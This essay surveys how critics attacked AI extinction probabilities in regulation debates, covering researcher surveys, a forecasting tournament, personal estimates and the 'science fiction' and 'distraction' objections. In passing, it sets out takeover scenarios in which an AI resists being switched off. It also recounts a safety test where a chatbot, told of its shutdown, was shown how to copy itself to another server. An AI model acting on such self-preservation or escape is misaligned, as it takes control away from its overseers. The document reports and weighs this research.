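# How critics have attacked AI extinction probabilities in fights over regulation

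## The figures in dispute and where they come from

An extinction probability is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, usually by a given date. Since 2023, supporters of AI regulation have cited such figures, often one near 10%, and opponents of regulation have attacked them. Opponents have called the risk science fiction and a distraction from the harm AI already causes. They have also objected that the numbers have no method behind them, cannot be proven wrong, and serve the interests of the people who state them.

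The figures come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and personal statements by well-known people in the field. In conversation, people tend to call all of them p(doom), though strictly a p(doom) is one person's own probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Many people who state one never specify what they count as a catastrophe or by when they expect it.

The best-known public warning about AI extinction gives no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts over 350 experts and public figures among the signatories. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind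 among them. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, so any percentage attached to it has to come from another source.

People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of an insurer who estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at past crashes among similar drivers. Those similar drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to work out the probability. The insurer has to judge which drivers are similar enough, such as whether they must live in the same city or be the same age, but there are plenty of crashes to count. AI has never driven humanity extinct, so there is nothing to count directly, and people instead offer a subjective probability, a number for how strongly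 they believe that something will happen. A person who answers "10%" thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Two people with the same evidence can give different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Most of the survey figures in the debate come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in the group's *FAQ* that it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The "5%" that circulated in the first months of the controversy comes from the 2022 survey. It was the median probability that 738 respondents gave for the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

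The 2023 round was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent to the extinction part saw one of three questions, which the 2024 preprint prints in full. The general version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second narrowed the cause to a human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third kept the general wording and added a limit of 100 years.

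*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers, which have little effect on the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* confused the two, giving 5% as the mean.

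Campaigners often prefer to cite the share of researchers who answered 10% or more. That share depends on the question's wording, so "38%" and "half" both have a basis in the same survey. Across the three extinction questions, it ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. On a separate question about how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" (defined in the survey as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) would be for humans, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

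AI Impacts superseded these figures in September 2026 with its next edition, which used answers collected in December 2024. The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, adds that with all three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 respondents after removing people they had invited by mistake. About one in ten of those invited replied, and critics object that people who reply may differ from people who do not. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the chart as showing that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

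The claim that the median doubled is true, but it probably overstates how far opinion moved, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers. When many of them answer 5 percent, the median can jump from 5 to 10 because a fairly small group of respondents changes its mind or a somewhat different group replies.

Phrasing also made a large difference in the same survey when the questions weren't about extinction. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Respondents who give a sizeable probability when prompted may also worry more about other things. In a different study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers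 an open question, only 3% named existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as their main concern.

The figures also depend on who answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the general question before anyone had spoken, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the audience as self-selected, so their answers do not represent a wider population. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a different outcome, extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, that others thought the risk was low, and that some declined to give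 an estimate because too little is known.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which demanded more of its participants than a survey does. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, meaning people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about geopolitics.

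Calibration and scoring rules are two tools for establishing such a record. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster has said "17%" several hundred times, roughly 17% of those events should have happened. A scoring rule is a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% therefore scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes extremely heavily.

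Neither tool works for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them. The institute therefore rewarded participants on its long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude is to think carefully oneself.

The participants worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and argument, with cash prizes for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would move the two groups towards a shared answer. In most risk categories, the groups did not converge. In its report on the tournament, the institute concedes that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

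The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Three quarters of them answered 1% or less, and the lowest quarter of their answers was too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published graph, according to AI as Normal Technology. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', after months in which each side had money to gain by persuading the other.

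Both camps can use these results. Advocates of regulation can argue that even a 0.38% chance of everyone dying is large, while sceptics can point out that the people with the best forecasting records were the least alarmed. Neither camp can treat the results as current, because the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's more recent work also covers events short of extinction. In spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

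### Personal figures, and what "10%" stands for

The most widely repeated figures come from famous people, and they are also the least precise. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, said in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in its case for a halt. He gave no date in that remark, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Personal estimates span almost the entire possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who regards it as effectively zero.

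By the autumn of 2026 the figure that people repeated was 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", although he had also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it"; International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put his own figure above 10% for "the next decade", which a summary line in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) turned into "this decade". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a range that starts at 10%.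 And *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a study of 272 experts, uses 10% as a threshold. The events behind these figures are not the same:

| Who | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024, median | 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
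| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None stated |
| 272 experts, on 18 of 24 separate risks | More than 10% | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030, with business as usual |

The definition in the bottom row would include a cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody. Yet NDTV reported that study directly after Hinton's estimate, and reduced its ratings of 24 separate risks to "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm.

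The meaning of these probabilities depends on the period they cover as much as on the event they describe. Hinton's 10% within a decade and the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 both refer to actual extinction. His figure is about three times theirs, but it covers a much shorter period. If each figure is spread evenly over its years, his comes to roughly 1.05% a year and theirs to roughly 0.04%, a ratio of more than 25. The even spread is artificial, because someone who fears machines smarter than people will expect the danger to be concentrated around their arrival.

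Some figures also depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks there is a 50% chance that governments or companies will act must put the overall risk at 35%, plus any risk from the case where they do act. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% but gave no period, so his figure cannot be ranked against Williams's.

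People tend to leave out the definitions when they quote the numbers aloud. On Washington State's public-affairs channel in November 2026, Aaron Scher described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would end in catastrophe. The question the researchers had answered also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs, and it did not set continued development as a condition.

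## 2023: "science fiction" and "a distraction from present harms"

The critics who drew the most attention in 2023 made two broad objections and mostly ignored the definitions and dates behind the extinction figures. The first objection was that the danger belongs in science fiction, because nobody had shown how existing AI systems could lead to human extinction. The second was that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.

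Critics often dismissed extinction risk as both science fiction and a distraction from present harms. In May 2023, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people AI already affects, and they warned readers to recognise science fiction presented as science. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that concentrating on it takes the focus away from things that matter now (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025).

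Neither objection depends on the other. Extinction could be a real possibility and talk of it could still crowd out work on biased algorithms, or it could be a fantasy that harms nobody. The science-fiction objection implies that a figure such as 10% should be close to zero, while the distraction objection implies that people do damage by repeating the figure even if it is accurate.

### The science-fiction objection

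Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had been making this objection for years before the figures became famous. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became the best-known scientists on the other side. In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the impulse to dominate others comes from evolution. Animals that had to compete for survival developed a survival instinct, which led to the impulse to dominate. AI did not evolve, so in their view it never acquired that instinct, and people who fear a machine takeover assume a motive that AI has no reason to have.

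LeCun repeated the argument in stronger language throughout 2023. In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". He had made the remark to the BBC at a Meta event in Paris. Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he also described the fear of a takeover there as a projection of human nature onto machines. In October he told the Financial Times that films like "The Terminator" had conditioned people to expect intelligent machines to compete with them. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) adds his view that current models were less intelligent than a cat. On Twitter he argued that even among humans, the smartest people are not the ones who dominate everybody else.

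Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a very large online audience, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The Center for AI Safety had published its one-sentence statement a week earlier, and because Ng respected some of the signatories, he promised to ask people who were worried. By Halloween he had done so, and he reported his conclusions in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some had told him that a malicious person might use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". The investor Marc Andreessen made a related complaint that year, asking for a testable hypothesis.

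Ng's complaint is more serious than the one about films. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction should be able to describe how it would happen, and Ng looked for a description but found none that satisfied him. The complaint about films is weaker because where an idea comes from has little bearing on whether it is true. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before anyone made one.

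Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, also made this objection. In May 2023 he wrote in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023) that films and sensational news had taught people to imagine "evil robots with red laser eyes rising to take over the world". Press Herald reported that he had said this "many times" and that he put data privacy, antitrust and AI's power to influence human behaviour ahead of the hypothetical end of humanity. He used the line again in Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when he was leading a House task force on AI.

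In the same article, Obernolte called AI's actual risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". But the image of robots with laser eyes makes the worry easier to dismiss than it should be, because an AI system would not need a robot body to do the kind of damage that Hinton and Bengio had in mind. In a blog post that same month, Bengio defined a "rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, whatever its instincts or motives.

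### From existing systems to extinction

A full answer to Ng would describe each step from existing AI systems to human extinction and give evidence for it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual steps, drawing on Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others.

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas had this problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then discovered that he couldn't eat.
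2. Whatever goal the machine has, some intermediate goals will help it get there, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
3. A machine that can improve its own design may go through repeated rounds of improvement, each of which makes it better at the next, until it is far more capable than any person.
4. People notice that the machine is not doing what they intended. They try to correct it or switch it off, and it resists, because a machine that is off cannot reach its goal.
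5. They fail, because by now the machine plans and persuades much better than they do.

Hinton answers the evolutionary argument with instrumental convergence. He told Quanta Magazine, for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that "any sufficiently intelligent agent that has the ability to create subgoals" will realise that it needs to survive, and it doesn't need a survival instinct to do so. An AI agent asked to book a flight can't finish the job if someone switches it off halfway through, so an agent that is good enough at planning around obstacles could treat being switched off as one of them.

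Hinton's argument seems right as a reply to LeCun and Zador. They identified one source of a survival drive and showed that machines lack it, which leaves open whether machines could acquire one elsewhere. But his reply doesn't establish that any existing system reasons like this, or would do so persistently enough to resist the people in charge of it.

Hinton has also cited evidence about existing systems, but it is weaker. He described a test in which researchers told a chatbot that it was about to be shut down, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's reporter found that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an invented company email saying that it was being shut down because the company no longer cared about renewable energy. The email also explained how the chatbot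 might copy itself onto the new server. Hinton told the reporter that he had relied on a paragraph in the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude 4.

The set-up is relevant to instrumental convergence because the researchers gave the chatbot an overriding goal and then threatened it. But they also gave it a method of escape. The chatbot's response to such strong hints is poor evidence of what a system would do without them, and even weaker evidence that it wants to survive "like we do".

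Some critics go further and treat the lack of evidence as evidence of safety. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should lower their probability of a near-term catastrophe because, after 60 years, nobody has observed recursive self-improvement (an AI system repeatedly making itself more capable) or strategic misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals against its makers' wishes). This inference is valid only if a real danger would probably have produced both by now. For most of those 60 years, computers could not hold a conversation, let alone redesign themselves. Hinton and LeCun would both have expected such machines to show neither behaviour, so its absence gives little reason to favour one's view over the other's. The paper also came out in December 2025, before AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026.

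In a better version of the objection, critics accept that a superintelligent machine might turn against people but ask why people would let it get that far. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In 2023 Blake Richards and his co-authors pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many opportunities to change course before they built one. Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he regarded AI as an existential risk himself, mainly through malicious use.

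Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and find ways to get resources without human help. This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence, in Bostrom's words, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It follows from this definition that people will struggle to stop a machine that is better than they are at persuasion and planning. Richards could accept this and still ask how anyone gets from a system that writes computer code to one that fits the definition, which is where Ng's question started.

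Misuse by people is a shorter route, because the machine needs no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Urbina and co-authors repurposed a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That step has been demonstrated and is not science fiction, but to cause extinction somebody would still have to make the substances, spread them and kill everyone on Earth. Some critics conclude that the sensible response is to guard against human recklessness and malice, and that superintelligence scenarios need little extra money. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people cannot tell which human failings are the most dangerous without also studying the extreme scenarios.

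People who accept the five-step outline can still disagree enormously about the overall probability of extinction. Suppose that extinction requires all five steps, and that someone gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability is then 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. Someone who gives each step 30% gets about 0.24%, which is 32 times lower, although neither person thinks any step is certain or absurd.

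To defend a figure of effectively zero, LeCun has to show that at least one step is close to impossible. He tried to do that with his evolutionary argument, but Hinton's reply defeats it. People who defend 10% also need reasons for the probability they assign to each step, because "it could happen" is as consistent with 0.24% as with 8%.

### The distraction objection

LeCun and Zador had also made this objection in Scientific American in 2019, writing that takeover scenarios distract from "more mundane but far more likely risks". But in 2023 its most forceful advocates were researchers and campaigners who wanted more regulation of AI companies.

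On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that its "fearmongering and AI hype" directed readers to imaginary digital minds and left out the harms companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take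 responsibility for what their products generate.

In his Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng warned that fear of extinction could lead governments to require licences for large AI models, which he thought would cripple open-source development. Gebru also said that talk of extinction was causing harm, but she feared that it would lead to too little regulation of the companies rather than too much. The sceptics therefore disagreed about regulation, and a politician who repeats their objection may be taking it from people who would oppose his bill.

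Critics argued that talk of extinction takes up limited legislative time, government money for AI policy and front-page space that would otherwise go to bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They said companies benefit, because a rule about a machine that doesn't exist yet costs them little, while a rule about the data they collect today could cost them a lot. Ng wrote in June 2023 that time regulators spend on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself is time they do not spend on data privacy, transparency or antitrust.

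*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial published that same month, described two more ways that talk of extinction could do harm. If it leads governments to see AI as all-powerful, they will race each other to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the discussion. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

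The claim that attention to extinction is taken away from present harms is doubtful. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might otherwise have run one about biased hiring software, but it might also have run one about football. The extinction story could even lead some readers to find out what else AI is doing.

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replied to Nature in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. In a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some demands from the two sides overlap. If companies had to document their training data and model designs, as Gebru and Bender's group proposed, the documents would also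 help anyone checking a model for dangerous abilities.

The critics' best real example was the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, reports that the signatories included Amnesty International and several international trade union confederations. They objected that the summit was closed to outsiders and gave too much attention to "speculation" about remote dangers from the most advanced AI, built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They had in mind harms such as an algorithm firing someone, a lender profiling a borrower by postcode, and police forces relying on discredited prediction software. Abby Burke of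 the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

Sunak's defence gave the critics some support. According to Computer Weekly, he said that AI's existential risks were "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit should focus on them. He also cited £100 million for a new taskforce, more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He had put a danger he considered remote at the centre of an international meeting, while organisations that work on present harms complained that he had left them out. The summit lasted two days and had a short guest list, so the two concerns did compete for space. It is harder to say whether the £100 million came at the expense of anything else, because nobody knows how the government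 would otherwise have used the money.

The objection continued after the summit. At a Lisbon technology conference in November 2025, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that nobody needs to wait ten years for a killer machine because "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes her in support of its conclusion. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the objection to the probabilities themselves. It argues that extinction risk distracts from observable harms, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence.

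Ng and LeCun have also argued that fear of extinction is itself a present harm. Ng reported in The Batch that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction and didn't want to be part of that. In May 2026 LeCun told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that extinction fears were "extremely destructive" and had left a small proportion of high school students depressed. They may well be right, but their evidence is anecdotal, and Ng's came from students on courses designed by a company in his investment fund's portfolio. If the danger is real, teenagers' distress is a reason to discuss it carefully rather than deny it.

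### Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested part of the distraction mechanism in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

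The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

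Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is correct, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harms than people in the control group.

The extinction headlines did what one would expect to beliefs about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on the ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

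| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The numbers in brackets are adjusted p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

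Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

Study 3 had more participants and found no such drop. It also asked everyone to rate all the statements, whereas the earlier studies had given each person one statement per category. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a range of plausible effects on the impact rating from about −0.2 to +0.4, and a fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. However, all the participants in Study 3 were American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so Study 3 couldn't rule out that British readers had reacted differently.

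Participants in every group of Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential harm, and AI as more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Research for campaigners fits with this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Their purpose differed from Hoes and Gilardi's, since they were looking for effective messages. But if extinction holds the public's attention so poorly, it probably isn't diverting much of it from unemployment.

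This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence against the version that concerned Gebru, Nature and the Bletchley signatories. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. More importantly, participants could rate extinction and biased hiring equally high, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them, as does a finance ministry with a fixed sum for AI policy. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or budgets, so even a precise estimate of zero effect would not show whether talk of extinction influences who gets invited to the next AI summit.

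### What happened in legislatures and companies

To assess that institutional version, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction objection as a two-premise argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, leads companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today.

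They accept that funding for generative AI grew to almost eight times its 2022 level, reaching $25.2 billion, while the warnings spread. But they think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the warnings, which is more plausible than Nature's explanation that the warnings attracted the investment.

They point out that academics and many others signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have also long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down, so executives don't need extinction talk to gain influence. But extinction talk could still have given AI executives extra influence in 2023, which was Kak's complaint.

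Their evidence about companies is the weakest. They cite Google's decision in February 2024 to take its Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators. A company that apologises for embarrassing pictures is protecting its brand, and its lobbyists could be telling legislators something different at the same time.

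The evidence about politicians is better, and it suggests that talk of extinction did not distract at least two governments from present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

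Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the objection are "largely unsupported", and add that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. But if, for example, attention to algorithmic bias grew by 20% in a year when it would have grown by 50% without the talk of extinction, the critics would still be right. Refuting them would require an estimate of how much attention present harms would have received without that talk, and a list of bills that governors signed doesn't provide one.

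They also accept that concern about extinction could cause some distraction from present harms. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort removing toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that work ineffective. They do not deny that the British summit emphasised existential risk, but say that one should expect this at an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The Bletchley signatories could reply that they were objecting to this very emphasis.

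Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter provoked Gebru and Bender's statement. His job there is a reason to check the paper's examples, which lean towards cases where present harms did get attention, but it doesn't affect whether ChatGPT better explains the investment boom.

The question about institutions was still open in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published that September, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention unresolved. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To settle the question, a researcher could count the hearings, staff and money that a government devoted to AI discrimination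 before and after May 2023, and compare them with the same counts in a country where extinction never became a political subject. In Britain, the critics would have to find something that lost money or staff when Sunak's taskforce gained its £100 million.

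## 2024: the argument that no method yields a usable probability

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate. They objected to high and low figures alike, including the near-zero probability implied by people who dismissed extinction as science fiction. Their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then called AI Snake Oil, is the fullest statement of this objection, and it drew detailed replies within two months.

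Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that they gave an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years. Anyone would want to see the evidence before taking the number seriously, and they think people should treat a 10% probability of AI extinction the same way. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: counting similar past events, calculating from a theory of how the event would happen, or offering a personal judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

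They think that even the superforecasters' low estimates may be far too high, but they do not conclude that the risk is zero, because "we just can't know for sure". They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they would like governments to use forecasts of more ordinary things, such as AI's effect on jobs. They accept that somebody might find a reliable method, though they don't expect it soon.

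### Counting past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers' estimates of crash risk might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they use, which is good enough to run a business. Political events are harder to forecast. Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

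To estimate the probability of AI extinction, people have suggested counting animal extinctions, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps with the two main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

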